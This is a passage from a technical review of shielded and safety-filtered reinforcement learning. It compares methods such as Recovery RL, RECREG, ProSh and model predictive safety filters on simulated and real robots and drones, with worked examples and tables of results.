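| M = 5 | 13.69 | 0.42 m | 175 | 35% |
| M = 10 | 6.18 | 0.30 m | 194 | 39% |
| M = 1, with a penalty for changing inputs | 15.86 | 0.44 m | 299 | 60% |

Increasing M from 1 to 10 reduced the drone's swings near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened more than twice as often, but earlier and more gently, so a higher intervention rate here meant better behaviour. Penalising changes in the inputs also reduced chattering, but a filter with this penalty can alter fast manoeuvres that are safe.

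Chattering also occurred on a simulated cart and pole even though the filter's model was very accurate, so a better model does not solve the problem. In tests on this system, which included policies trained with PPO and SAC, the multi-step filter reduced the rate of change by up to 73%. Each calculation took 7% longer with M = 2 and 60% longer with M = 10. The filter must also run the policy on simulated states, so this version would not work with a human pilot.

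Chattering can also undermine safety. The filter's guarantee depends on its model's error staying below a limit, which engineers estimate from ordinary flights. Rapid switching between opposite inputs can push the error above that limit.

Training with the filter active can reduce chattering, because the filter's corrections reduce the agent's return, and a penalty for corrections reduces it further. *Safety Filtering While Training* combined both methods with training episodes that started only from safe states. On a simulated drone, this lowered the input rate of change from 16.4 to between 9.4 and 3.0, depending on the size of the penalty.

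### Few violations and no progress

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) reports several shielded agents that commit few violations but never reach their goal. Its comparisons suggest causes other than the shield.

The agents had to cross a simulated city of 43 by 43 cells and received a reward of 1 only on arrival. A forbidden military zone always blocked the direct route, and half the episodes also had pedestrians around a school. Some agents chose a single move at each step, while others chose among four options, each leading to the next intersection in one direction.

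Ascari and colleagues propose a method that shields whole options. A safety critic estimates the probability that an option will finish without a violation. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by this estimate, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the policy gives two options equal probability and the critic's estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks the safer one 90% of the time.

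Agents that chose single moves never learned to reach the goal, with or without a shield. The shield could in principle have made the agent stand still more often, because standing still is always safe under its rules. If three of the four neighbouring cells were dangerous, an agent that chose at random would stand still half the time with the shield and a fifth of the time without it. But the unshielded agent failed too, so the results give no evidence that the shield caused the failure.

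The length of the route is a better explanation. The best agents' return of about 0.61, with a discount factor of 0.995, corresponds to a route of about 100 steps. An agent moving at random on an open grid is typically only about 25 cells from where it started after 800 steps, the episode limit. Choosing intersections instead of single moves makes the goal much easier to find. On a smaller map, where the goal was 20 cells away, agents with the one-step shield reached nearly the best return. Ascari and colleagues likewise conclude that options work better in tasks with long horizons.

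On the large map, agents with option shielding solved the task. When the critic learned alongside the policy, these agents committed 87% fewer violations than unshielded agents that chose among the same options. Training the critic beforehand brought violations close to zero but required a separate phase of data collection.

Penalties stopped agents from reaching the goal. Unshielded agents that chose among options solved the large map when a violation ended the episode but carried no penalty. When Ascari and colleagues added a penalty, the return was zero at all six sizes they tried, from 0.1 to 1.0. Another method automatically raises the penalty while violations exceed a limit. The table shows its results with the limit set to zero, averaged over three training runs.

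| Speed at which the penalty rises | Return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

The returns in the middle rows are almost exactly two thirds and one third of the return in the top row, so probably two of the three runs solved the task at a speed of 0.02 and only one did at 0.05. If so, violations fell from row to row largely because fewer agents reached the goal, and only the returns show this.

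## Robot simulators and drones: results by type of shield

A shield for a robot needs a model of how commands change the robot's position and speed. This can be a simple linear estimate of the next time step or a more demanding planner that looks 20 steps ahead, and the choice affects what the agent learns and how long training takes.

### A linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed one of the simplest designs. Their safety layer keeps measured quantities, such as the temperature of a data centre, below fixed limits. It assumes that the next value of a quantity will be

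c′ = c + g(s) · a,

where c is the present value and a is the action. A small neural network supplies g(s), an estimate of how strongly each part of the action affects the quantity in state s. If c′ would exceed the limit C, the layer subtracts λg(s) from the action, with

λ = (c + g(s) · a − C) / (g(s) · g(s)).

Suppose a room is at 24 degrees and the limit is 25. Slowing the fans by one unit warms the room by 2 degrees, and slowing the pumps by one unit warms it by 1, so g(s) is (2, 1). The agent proposes to slow the fans by 0.5 and the pumps by 1, which would bring the room to 26 degrees. Then λ is 1/5, and the layer instead slows the fans by 0.1 and the pumps by 0.8. This projection brings the predicted temperature to exactly 25 by making the smallest change to the action that meets the limit.

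The calculation takes only a few arithmetic operations, but it gives the nearest safe action only if a single limit requires a correction. If a robot approaches two walls at once, the layer applies the correction with the largest λ and ignores the other. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their experiments.

The network was trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task before the agent began to learn. When the agent instead repeated one random action for a whole episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. A shield's average prediction error can therefore be a poor guide to how well it works, and varied training data may matter more.

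The experiments used two kinds of simulated task. In the ball tasks, the agent set a ball's velocity to follow a target that jumped to a new place every 2 seconds. In the spaceship tasks, it fired thrusters to reach a fixed target, either between two parallel walls or inside a diamond-shaped arena. Leaving the permitted area ended the episode. The agents learned with DDPG, the off-policy algorithm that TD3 builds on. Dalal and colleagues compared the layer against both no protection and a penalty for coming close to the walls, using the best of six penalty zones for each task. They trained each version ten times.

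| Task | No protection | Penalty near the walls | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, one dimension | Reasonable return | Higher return | Highest return, much faster |
| Ball, three dimensions | Reasonable return only in the better runs | Higher return | Highest return, much faster |
| Spaceship, both tasks | No useful policy | Very negative return | High return, very fast |

Only the agents with the safety layer had no violations. The layer clearly sped up learning, although Dalal and colleagues show this in learning curves and give no speed-up factor.

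The spaceship tasks resemble the grid worlds where shields helped most. The ship earned 1,000 points at the target and nothing on the way, so an agent that kept hitting walls rarely found any reward. Reward was also harder to find in the three-dimensional ball task than in the one-dimensional one. In both, the ball earned a reward only within about 0.32 of the target. This zone covers at least 52% of the ball's range in one dimension, so even a clumsy agent finds it quickly, but at most 13% of the cube in three dimensions.

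The layer also had little opportunity to lower the best possible return in the ball tasks, because it acted only within 0.1 of the edge and the target always stayed at least 0.2 away. A task that rewards driving along a wall would be a harder test.

The very negative returns in the comparison with penalties must include the penalty itself, because the spaceship's ordinary reward is never negative. They indicate that the ship spent time near the walls, but they aren't on the same scale as the other returns.

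The count of zero violations excludes the random episodes used to train the network, which ended whenever the agent left the permitted area. The layer also looks only one step ahead and uses a fixed safety margin to allow for momentum. In the corridor, this margin was 5% of the distance between the walls, and a faster ship would need a wider one. *Safety Filtering While Training* later used this layer as a baseline in drone experiments. The baseline did not converge, which the paper attributes to the number of dimensions and the difficulty of keeping the drone safe.

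### Replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks

Dalal and colleagues used only projection, so their results cannot show whether another intervention would have worked better. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking, using the same safe set for all three.

Their agents had to keep a pendulum upright or hold a small drone in place against random disturbances. The drone could move only in a vertical plane, so six numbers described its state and two described its action. The researchers trained TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with a finite set. They trained each combination ten times, for 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. The replacement shield chose substitute actions at random from the safe ones.

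None of the shielded agents violated the safety requirement. The unshielded agents violated it in both tasks, even after their rewards had levelled off. The shielded agents also started with higher rewards and converged about as fast as the unshielded ones, or faster.

Replacement gave the highest average reward on the drone when the algorithms stored the proposed action with the reward of the executed one. It also intervened significantly less often than projection. The earlier example of a car whose safe accelerations run from −1 to 0.6 suggests why. Suppose an acceleration a has a value of 10 − (a − 0.5)², so that 0.5 is best, and the agent proposes 0.9. Projection executes 0.6, which has a value of 9.99, so the agent has almost no reason to stop proposing 0.9. Random replacement executes actions with an average value of 9.30, which in effect penalizes unsafe proposals and gives the agent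 a much stronger reason to propose 0.5.

An explicit penalty should therefore help projection in particular, and it did. The table shows the drone results, averaged over the five algorithms.

| What the algorithm stores | Effect with replacement | Effect with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Good reward | Much lower reward than replacement |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Highest reward, fewest interventions | Highest reward, fewest interventions |
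| Executed action | Lower reward than with the proposed action | Higher reward than with the proposed action |
| Both | Lower reward than with the proposed action | Higher reward than with the proposed action |

With the penalty, both kinds of shielded agent earned more than the average unshielded agent. Much of projection's poor result therefore came from how the algorithm recorded the corrections. Small numerical errors also sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so the shield had to use an earlier result or a fallback.

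Storing the executed action particularly harmed PPO, as expected for an on-policy algorithm. On the pendulum, PPO with a finite set of actions averaged −0.52 when it used projection and stored executed actions, and the shield still changed 28% of its actions after training. TD3, which is off-policy, also used projection and stored executed actions, but it averaged −0.07 and needed no corrections.

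Masking is harder to judge, because the experiment used a very restrictive form of it for continuous actions. The method rescales the agent's full range of actions to fit inside a box of safe actions. The box must have sides parallel to the action axes and the same centre as the full range. If the full range is −1 to 1 and the safe range is −1 to 0.6, the largest such box runs from −0.6 to 0.6 and leaves out a quarter of the safe actions.

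The loss can be far greater with two-dimensional actions. Suppose both parts of an action range from −1 to 1, and the action is safe if their sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The safe actions form a diagonal strip, and the largest permitted box covers only 14% of it. This probably explains why the method did well on the pendulum, which has one-dimensional actions, but gave mixed results on the drone. The average for masking also includes the two algorithms that choose from a finite list of actions, where ordinary masking isn't restricted to boxes and performed well. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against masking in general. Stolz and colleagues later developed masks that can follow other shapes.

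Both tasks also reward the agent for staying near the middle of the safe set, so a random safe action does little harm because the agent can soon return there. If the best route ran along the edge of the safe set, random safe actions could repeatedly push the agent off that route, while projection would keep it close. This might change the ranking of the three interventions.

### A filter that plans ahead

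*Safety Filtering While Training* tested projection on a task where the agent has a reason to approach the limits. A simulated Crazyflie drone had to fly a figure eight in 5 seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking them. The task also limited the drone's speed, tilt and rotation rate.

The shield was a model predictive safety filter, like those in the chattering experiments. At each step, it planned the next 20 commands, covering 0.4 seconds. The plan had to keep the drone within its limits despite errors in the model, and end in a set of states where a simple controller could keep it safe.

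The researchers trained PPO agents with three changes:

1. The filter corrected every action during training. PPO stored the proposed action together with the result of the executed one.
2. The agent lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, multiplied by a weight α.
3. Each episode started from a state for which the filter could find a safe plan. If it found none, the program drew another starting state.

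The experiments covered every combination of these three changes. Filtering the actions reduced violations to nearly zero. Safe starting states made learning much faster and raised the final return. The penalty for corrections made the drone fly more smoothly and could raise the return, depending on α. Combining all three changes gave the highest return, the fastest learning and the fewest violations during training.

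Part of the benefit therefore came from screening starting states rather than correcting actions. An agent that starts in a state where a violation is already unavoidable wastes the beginning of its episode. A filter can prevent this by checking only the starting state, which takes much less computing time than filtering every step.

The main comparison was between agents trained with all three changes and agents trained without a filter. Some of the unfiltered agents lost a fixed amount of reward, β, for each violation. Each version had five training runs. The researchers tested the trained agents from 100 safe starting states, with the filter on and off. The highest possible return was 250.

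| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
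| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

The remaining 0.22% of violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty, so that it could always find a solution. With the filter on, none of the trained agents violated the limits in the tests.

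Unfiltered agents with no penalty needed 2.5 times as many steps as filtered agents to pass a return of 200. The filtered agents probably gained from better starting states and from practising under the same corrections they would face in the test. Preventing early crashes could explain faster learning in the grid worlds but not here, because violations did not end episodes. The researchers kept episodes running because the unfiltered agents otherwise failed to converge.

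The filter's benefit is smaller against penalised agents, which are a fairer comparison. The fastest filtered agent (α = 10) needed only 1.8 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 than the fastest-learning penalised agent (β = 0.01). The best filtered return, 214.1, was 7% above the unpenalised baseline but only 2% above the best penalised return. That 2% is 3.8 points, while results varied by about 14 points around each average across starting states and training runs. The evidence for faster learning and fewer violations is therefore much stronger than for a higher final return.

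### Removing the filter

The agents trained without the filter performed best when they also flew without it, with returns of up to 229.0. Adding the filter after training lowered their returns by 8 to 22 points. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the filter stops the drone from following the path beyond the limits. But these agents had also never learned how the filter changes their commands, and some of the agents trained with it did better under the same limits.

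The filtered agents, by contrast, came to depend on the filter's corrections when the penalty was weak (α = 1). They earned 214.1 with the filter on and 31.2 with it off.

With α at 10, the average return was 210.7 both with and without the filter. Without the filter, however, the results varied much more (by about 50 points, compared with 14), and the agents still violated the limits. Raising α to 100 lowered the return to about 202 in both tests. A designer who intends to keep the filter would choose α = 1, which gave the highest filtered return. If the filter might fail or be switched off, α = 10 could be the better choice despite an average return 3.4 points lower, although the drone would still not be safe without the filter.

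The best return was 229.0 without a filter and 214.1 with one. The difference of 14.9 points is a rough estimate of the return lost to the constraint and the filter's conservatism together, since both figures come from trained agents.

### A real Crazyflie

The same researchers also flew a real Crazyflie. They trained the agents in a more detailed simulator that included the drone's internal software, randomly varied the dynamics and added noise to the observations. Each version then made five flights with the filter on, tracing a horizontal figure eight twice in 15 seconds. The highest possible return was 375.

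| Training | Return on the real drone | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 263.5 | 47.7% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 311.7 | 14.3% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 11.9% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 316.1 | 6.3% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 | 2.7% |

Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% over the unpenalised baseline. A simple penalty for violations raised it almost as much. The best filtered agent's return was only about 1.4% higher than the return with the penalty.

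No setting had both the highest return and the fewest violations. The agent with α at 10 had the fewest violations in training, one-seventeenth as many as the unpenalised baseline, but its return was lower than that of the baseline with β at 1. The penalty seems to have made the agent fly too cautiously, as high penalties did in the first simulation.

The filter was also less reliable here. Its model's errors reached 0.127, but the researchers designed the filter for errors of at most 0.052 because they treated the largest ones as outliers. Designing for the larger errors would have made the filter more cautious. The flights show that policies trained with a filter can transfer from a simulator to a real drone, but not how many crashes the filter would prevent if the agent trained on the real drone from the start.

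### Learning when to act

Most shields check an agent's actions at fixed time steps. In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), the agent also decides how long to wait before its next command. Longer waits mean fewer measurements, calculations and radio messages, but they give the robot more time to drift off balance.

The shield predicts the robot's tilt at the end of the chosen interval with a linear model. If the prediction exceeds a threshold (8.6 degrees for the pendulum), a standard balancing controller takes over and the shield selects the shortest interval. The agent loses 100 points for each intervention and 1,000 for an episode that ends in failure.

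The researchers tested the shield on a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a drone flying in a vertical plane. They trained DQN agents for a million steps, with three runs per version. The table gives the average interval between commands for the best policy saved during each run. The "penalty only" agents had no override, but they lost reward whenever the prediction exceeded the threshold, and the size of this penalty adjusted during training.

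| Task | Shield | No shield and no shield penalty | Penalty only | Steps above the tilt threshold, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.304 s | 8.0% |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.149 s | 0.0% |
| Planar drone | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 0.188 s | 35.4% |

Removing the shield shortened the intervals on all three tasks, by factors of 1.27 to 1.84. It also let the robots stray further. Assuming every episode ran for its full 50 seconds, the cart's typical distance from the centre rose from about 0.42 m to 0.82 m, and the drone's sideways distance from 0.33 m to 0.99 m.

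Haroon and colleagues removed the override and its penalty together, so this comparison alone cannot separate their effects. On the cart and the drone, the penalty-only agents had even shorter intervals than agents with neither an override nor a penalty. A penalty without an override was therefore not enough, although these agents used a different kind of penalty from the shielded ones.

With the best shielded policies, the shield acted on only 0.4% of steps on the pendulum, 0.04% on the cart and 2% on the drone, so it probably had most of its effect during training. An agent can try a long interval more freely if a mistake is corrected instead of ending the episode.

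Using the best saved policy makes these results look better than those at the end of training. By the end, the shielded agents' average interval had fallen from 0.308 to 0.150 seconds on the cart and from 0.281 to 0.151 seconds on the drone. By then, the shield was acting on about 12% of steps in both tasks. The shield did not prevent unstable learning, so anyone using this method would need to save and test policies during training.

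Haroon and colleagues list no steps above the tilt threshold for the shielded agents, arguing that the override rules them out. But their proof shows only that the balancing controller reduces a combined measure of the robot's deviations under a linear model, so the tilt itself could still grow briefly before it shrinks.

The learning algorithm also mattered. PPO agents either chose the shortest interval or kept triggering the shield, and their best average interval on the pendulum was about 0.09 seconds. Haroon and colleagues suggest that DQN and SAC learn more from rare, large penalties because they store and reuse old experience. PPO did not have this problem in the figure-eight task, where the penalty grew smoothly with the size of the correction.

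On a harder drone task, with full three-dimensional flight and 12 state variables, removing the shield hardly changed the interval (0.302 seconds with it and 0.310 without), but the drone tilted about twice as much. SAC agents with only a penalty matched the shielded interval and had no violations. The balancing controller was not provably safe on this task, but the trained agent never triggered it. These results come from a single training run per version, so they are less certain than the DQN results.

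### Steps saved and time spent

The four studies measure learning differently, so their gains cannot be compared directly. Dalal and colleagues found the largest gain in final return, because their unshielded spaceships learned nothing useful. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, the unshielded agents could also solve the tasks, and the shield mostly improved the early rewards. On the figure-eight task, the gain was large early on but small at the end. Haroon and colleagues' main result is a longer interval between commands, which does not in itself mean better control. On all three of their simpler tasks, a conventional controller with shorter intervals held the robot much closer to its target.

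The early speed-up also depends on which return is used as the target. In the figure-eight task, the filtered agents reached 80% of their own final return ten times faster than the unpenalised baseline, but passed a return of 200 only 2.5 times faster. The table combines these speed-ups with the time per training step, which was about five times longer with the filter.

| Finishing line | Baseline | Saving in steps | Computing time compared with the baseline |
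|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of own final return | No penalty | 10-fold | 0.5 times |
| Return of 200 | No penalty | 2.5-fold | 2 times |
| 80% of own final return | Fastest penalised agent | 7-fold | 0.7 times |
| Return of 200 | Fastest penalised agent | 1.8-fold | 2.8 times |

The filter therefore saved computing time if a roughly competent policy was enough, but added to it if the goal was a return of 200. The result also depends on the simulator. In the more detailed Crazyflie simulator, a filtered step took only 14% longer than an unfiltered one, because the simulation was slow. Training there with 2.5 times fewer steps would cut the computing time by more than half.

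Simpler shields add less time per step but may need more preparation. Dalal and colleagues' correction takes very little computation, but the 1,000 random episodes used to prepare it could take up to 4 hours of operation in the spaceship corridor and 12 hours in the arena, and would include collisions on a physical robot. Krasowski and colleagues point out that replacing unsafe actions with a fallback policy requires only one safe action per state, while masking requires all of them. Their method for finding the full range of safe actions takes too much computation for systems with many dimensions.

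On a physical robot, environment steps usually matter more than computing time. The figure-eight drone acts 50 times per second, which leaves 20 milliseconds per step. The filter added roughly 9 to 12 milliseconds, so a computer as fast as the one in the study could run it between commands. A 2.5-fold saving in steps would then reduce flying time by the same factor.

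## Imperfect shields: learned safety critics, recovery policies and Atari games

The shields in the robot experiments relied on a model of the robot written down or fitted in advance. No such model is available for a gripper that works from camera images, or for most Atari games. The shield then has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous, and it sometimes lets a dangerous action through (a miss) or blocks a harmless one (a false alarm).

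### Misses and false alarms

If the only route to a goal takes 40 harmless steps and the shield wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, the chance that it allows all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The effect on learning depends on whether the shield blocks the same steps on every attempt.

If errors occur independently at each step, as with a noisy sensor, the route is open on 45% of attempts, and the agent needs about 2.2 attempts on average to get through. If it can wait and propose the same action again, the errors add less than one step in total.

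If each error is fixed to a particular state and action, the route has a 45% chance of being open. In the other 55% of cases, the shield blocks it however long the agent trains. A neural network gives the same estimate whenever it receives the same input, so a learned shield's errors are mostly fixed until the network changes.

Fixed errors do less harm when the agent has alternative routes. If two 40-step routes share no steps, the chance that false alarms close both is 31%, and with five such routes the chance that all are closed falls to 5%. The same false-alarm rate can therefore be harmless in an open field but keep the agent from reaching its goal in a corridor.

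Dangerous actions that the shield misses cause violations. If an agent proposes five dangerous actions per episode and the shield misses 2% of them, about 10% of episodes contain a violation. The shield can learn from these violations but not from false alarms, because the agent never executes the blocked actions. A shield that learns only from executed actions therefore tends to correct its misses and keep its false alarms. Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shields avoided this by letting the agent ignore the shield on some steps.

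### How a safety critic learns

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs to satisfy

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if the state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes there, and γ_risk is a discount factor. The algorithm takes recorded steps and adjusts the network to bring the left side closer to the right.

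The critic's discount factor, γ_risk, determines how early the shield can intervene. If a crash is certain in 12 steps and γ_risk is 0.9, the correct estimate is 0.9¹², or 0.28, and a shield with a threshold of 0.3 would let the agent continue. With γ_risk at 0.99, the estimate is 0.89, and the same shield would intervene. With γ_risk at 1, the estimate is the undiscounted probability that a violation ever occurs.

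A critic is least reliable early in training. One reason is that it first learns to recognise only the crash itself, then the state just before it, then the one before that, so a warning 12 steps ahead takes many updates. It also has few crashes to learn from. If one step in 200 ends in a crash, the first 1,000 steps contain about five. The agent's behaviour is also changing quickly, which changes the risk the critic has to estimate.

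The network's initial estimates matter too, because the shield misses almost everything if they start near 0 and blocks almost everything if they start near 1. In the second case, the agent collects little data that could lower the estimates.

Making a safety critic pessimistic reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate risk and uses it to reject proposed actions. On simulated navigation, manipulation and locomotion tasks, agents with this critic failed significantly less often during training than agents with earlier methods, and their task performance was competitive.

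Pessimism can still hurt performance when there is only one good route. If it raised the false-alarm rate on the 40-step route from 2% to 5%, the chance of an open route would fall from 45% to 13%. The extra false alarms also tend to block unfamiliar actions, which the agent needs to try when exploring. The agent then explores outward slowly from what it already knows and may never reach states that it cannot approach in small steps.

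### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues give the agent two policies. The task policy learns with SAC only to maximise reward, while the recovery policy learns to minimise the critic's risk estimate. When the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Many other shields use fixed braking manoeuvres as the fallback.

The researchers pretrained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations so that the shield would not rely on an untrained critic. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent in various parts of the environment and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the gripper tasks, they guided the gripper towards a block and added random movements when it got close, so that it was likely to knock something over. These records stayed in the critic's training data afterwards, so the critic kept training on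 failures even when the shield prevented new ones.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks. Three involved navigating in two dimensions, and a fourth involved navigating from images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it, in one case with a moving obstacle. A violation ended the episode. The researchers ran each method ten times and compared Recovery RL with an unprotected agent and five other safe-learning methods.

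The main measure in the Recovery RL paper was the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. But the ratio alone can favour an overly cautious agent. An agent with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11.

When the gripper lifted the block without the moving obstacle, Recovery RL had the most total successes and the fewest total violations. Across the tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues report that it had fewer violations than the other methods, a similar success rate and faster improvement in reward.

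The critic alone cannot explain these gains, because four of the five other methods used the same prepared critic. One of them also rejected actions with a high risk estimate, as a shield does, but trained a single policy for both reward and safety. The gains more likely come from using separate policies for the two goals.

The quality of the recovery policy also mattered. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested one recovery policy that learned its actions directly and another that planned them with a learned model of the environment. Both beat the other methods at navigation, but only the planning policy clearly beat them with the gripper. The researchers suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

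They then removed parts of the method in the block-lifting task without the moving obstacle.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No preparation with recorded violations | Much worse |
| No further updates to the critic and recovery policy during training | Somewhat worse |
| 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000 | Still good |
| Fewer than 1,000 recorded steps | Significantly worse |
| Storing the executed action instead of the proposed one | Agent rarely succeeded |

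Pretraining the critic therefore mattered more than updating it during training. The last row matches Krasowski and colleagues' result on the drone, where replacement also worked better when the algorithm stored the proposed action. If the algorithm records only the recovery action, the task policy never learns the consequences of the action it proposed.

The comparisons count violations during the main training but not those in the recorded data. That data must still include failures, although a person can supervise them or take them from earlier work on the same robot.

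In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had therefore usually detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to escape. Lowering the threshold could trigger recovery earlier but would also block more harmless actions. Improving the recovery policy would avoid that trade-off.

The researchers also tested the method on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate arms. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. Over three runs per method, the researchers' method had a ratio of successes to violations about three times that of the next best method. This is encouraging for learning from images on real hardware, but three runs give only a rough estimate.

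### Interventions the agent did not need

Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of continuing with the agent's current pair of policies. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue in *RECREG* that this can make the shield intervene unnecessarily.

Suppose a robot proposes to enter a narrow passage, and the limit on crash risk is 5%. A careful policy would get through with a 1% risk of crashing, but the robot's current policies would crash 20% of the time. Recovery RL blocks the proposal because 20% is over the limit. RECREG trains a backup policy solely for safety, and estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then switching to that policy. It allows the robot to enter, and the backup policy can still take over inside the passage. The difference should be greatest early in training, when the robot's own policies are still poor.

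An agent can take an acceptable risk again and again, so RECREG adds a second limit by dividing the total permitted risk among the steps. An even split of 5% over 400 steps allows 0.0125% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli call an even split typically too conservative, and describe keeping a running budget and subtracting only the immediate risk of each action.

RECREG reportedly balanced safety and return more reliably than the other methods, including Recovery RL, in a set of small environments. However, the thresholds may have put Recovery RL at a disadvantage. On most tasks, its threshold was the total permitted risk divided by the episode length, although its critic estimates risk over the rest of the episode. With a 5% limit and a 400-step episode, the threshold would be 0.0125%. A policy with a total risk of 1% would be well within the limit, but its risk estimate at the start of the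 episode, before discounting, would be 80 times the threshold. The argument about needless interventions is sound, but this comparison probably exaggerates their number.

Goodall and Belardinelli also object to how Recovery RL trains the task policy. If the critic misses a dangerous action early on and the agent earns a high reward from it, the task policy may keep proposing that action after the critic has improved. RECREG gives every rejected action a value of zero to prevent this.

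For example, suppose a dangerous action has an estimated value of 10 from a lucky early success, the best safe action has a value of 5, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. If the recovery policy's substitute has a value of 4, an algorithm that stores the proposed action with the substitute's result needs 18 updates to bring the dangerous action's estimate below 5. With a target of zero, it needs 7. If the substitute has a value of 6, storing its result never brings the estimate below 5. The high estimate is harmless while the shield stays on, but the agent may keep triggering the shield.

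Setting the value to zero works only if rewards are never negative, as RECREG's convergence proof assumes. If the agent lost a point at every step, zero would be better than any return it could get, and the rule would encourage it to propose dangerous actions.

### The same shield with different knowledge

RECREG has three versions, which estimate risk differently. The exact version uses the true transition probabilities, the model-based version estimates them by counting transitions, and the model-free version learns a safety critic. The table compares them with unshielded Q-learning. The maximum return in each task is 1, and the figure in brackets is the share of safe episodes late in training. Bridge Crossing required 95% of episodes to be safe, and the other two tasks required 99%.

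| Task | No shield | Model-free | Model-based | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Crossing | 0.303 (36.8%) | 0.998 (99.8%) | 0.997 (99.8%) | 1.000 (100%) |
| Bridge Crossing V2 | 0.986 (98.6%) | 0.665 (99.5%) | 0.681 (98.5%) | not tested |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.989 (39.6%) | 0.912 (89.4%) | 0.063 (98.4%) | 0.995 (99.7%) |

In the two bridge tasks, the agent had to cross a slippery 20 by 20 grid without stepping into lava. In the first, the agent usually failed without the shield but almost always succeeded with it. In the second, the unshielded agent was already safe in 98.6% of episodes, and the learned shields reduced its return by about a third. Returns with these shields varied widely between runs. A persistent false alarm may have blocked the route in some runs, but slow learning could also explain the variation.

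Mini Pac-Man shows both kinds of error. The agent had to collect one piece of food while avoiding a ghost for up to 100 steps. The model-free shield missed too many dangers, and about one episode in ten was unsafe. The model-based shield came close to meeting the safety requirement, but its agent hardly ever collected the food. The agent with the exact shield was safer than both and had the highest return, so the safety requirement itself reduced its return very little here. Most of the model-based agent's lost return must therefore have come from conservatism and incomplete learning.

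Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such failures to the difficulty of estimation and exploration in larger environments. Mini Pac-Man has only 8,124 states, which is small for a game, but under the paper's formula and settings, the model-based guarantee requires roughly 18 trillion visits to every state-action pair. The guarantee is therefore of no practical use, so the experiments are better evidence of how the shield behaves. The model-based version was also slow, running at about 27 steps per second in this game when it checked risk by simulating paths, compared with 2,600 for the other two.

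### A budget for risk

A conventional shield checks each action separately, which can rule out the best policy when the requirement limits average harm instead of forbidding it. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) give a small example in *PROSH*. One action has a reward of 1 and a harm of 1, the other has zero reward and zero harm, and the average harm may be at most 0.5. The best policy takes each action half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5, but a shield that blocks the harmful action reduces the return to zero.

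The ProSh method gives the agent a budget for expected future cost. The agent's policy assigns each action a probability and part of the budget. A learned critic estimates the lowest cost that could follow each action. If the average cost of the proposed mix of actions exceeds the budget, the shield shifts just enough probability to the safest known action to bring the average within it.

Suppose the budget is 2, the agent's mixture has an expected cost of 5 and the safest action has an expected cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, the shield gives the safest action a weight λ such that 5(1 − λ) + λ = 2, so λ is 0.75. The agent follows its own mixture on the remaining quarter of such occasions, so it can still occasionally try high-cost actions that a conventional shield would block.

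The method's safety depends on the critic. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ_c),

where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c at 0.99, an error of 0.05 could add 10 to the cost, which is as much as the entire limit in four of the paper's six tests. Starting with a smaller budget provides a margin but makes the shield more conservative. The researchers suggest a margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy as a way to ensure safety early in training.
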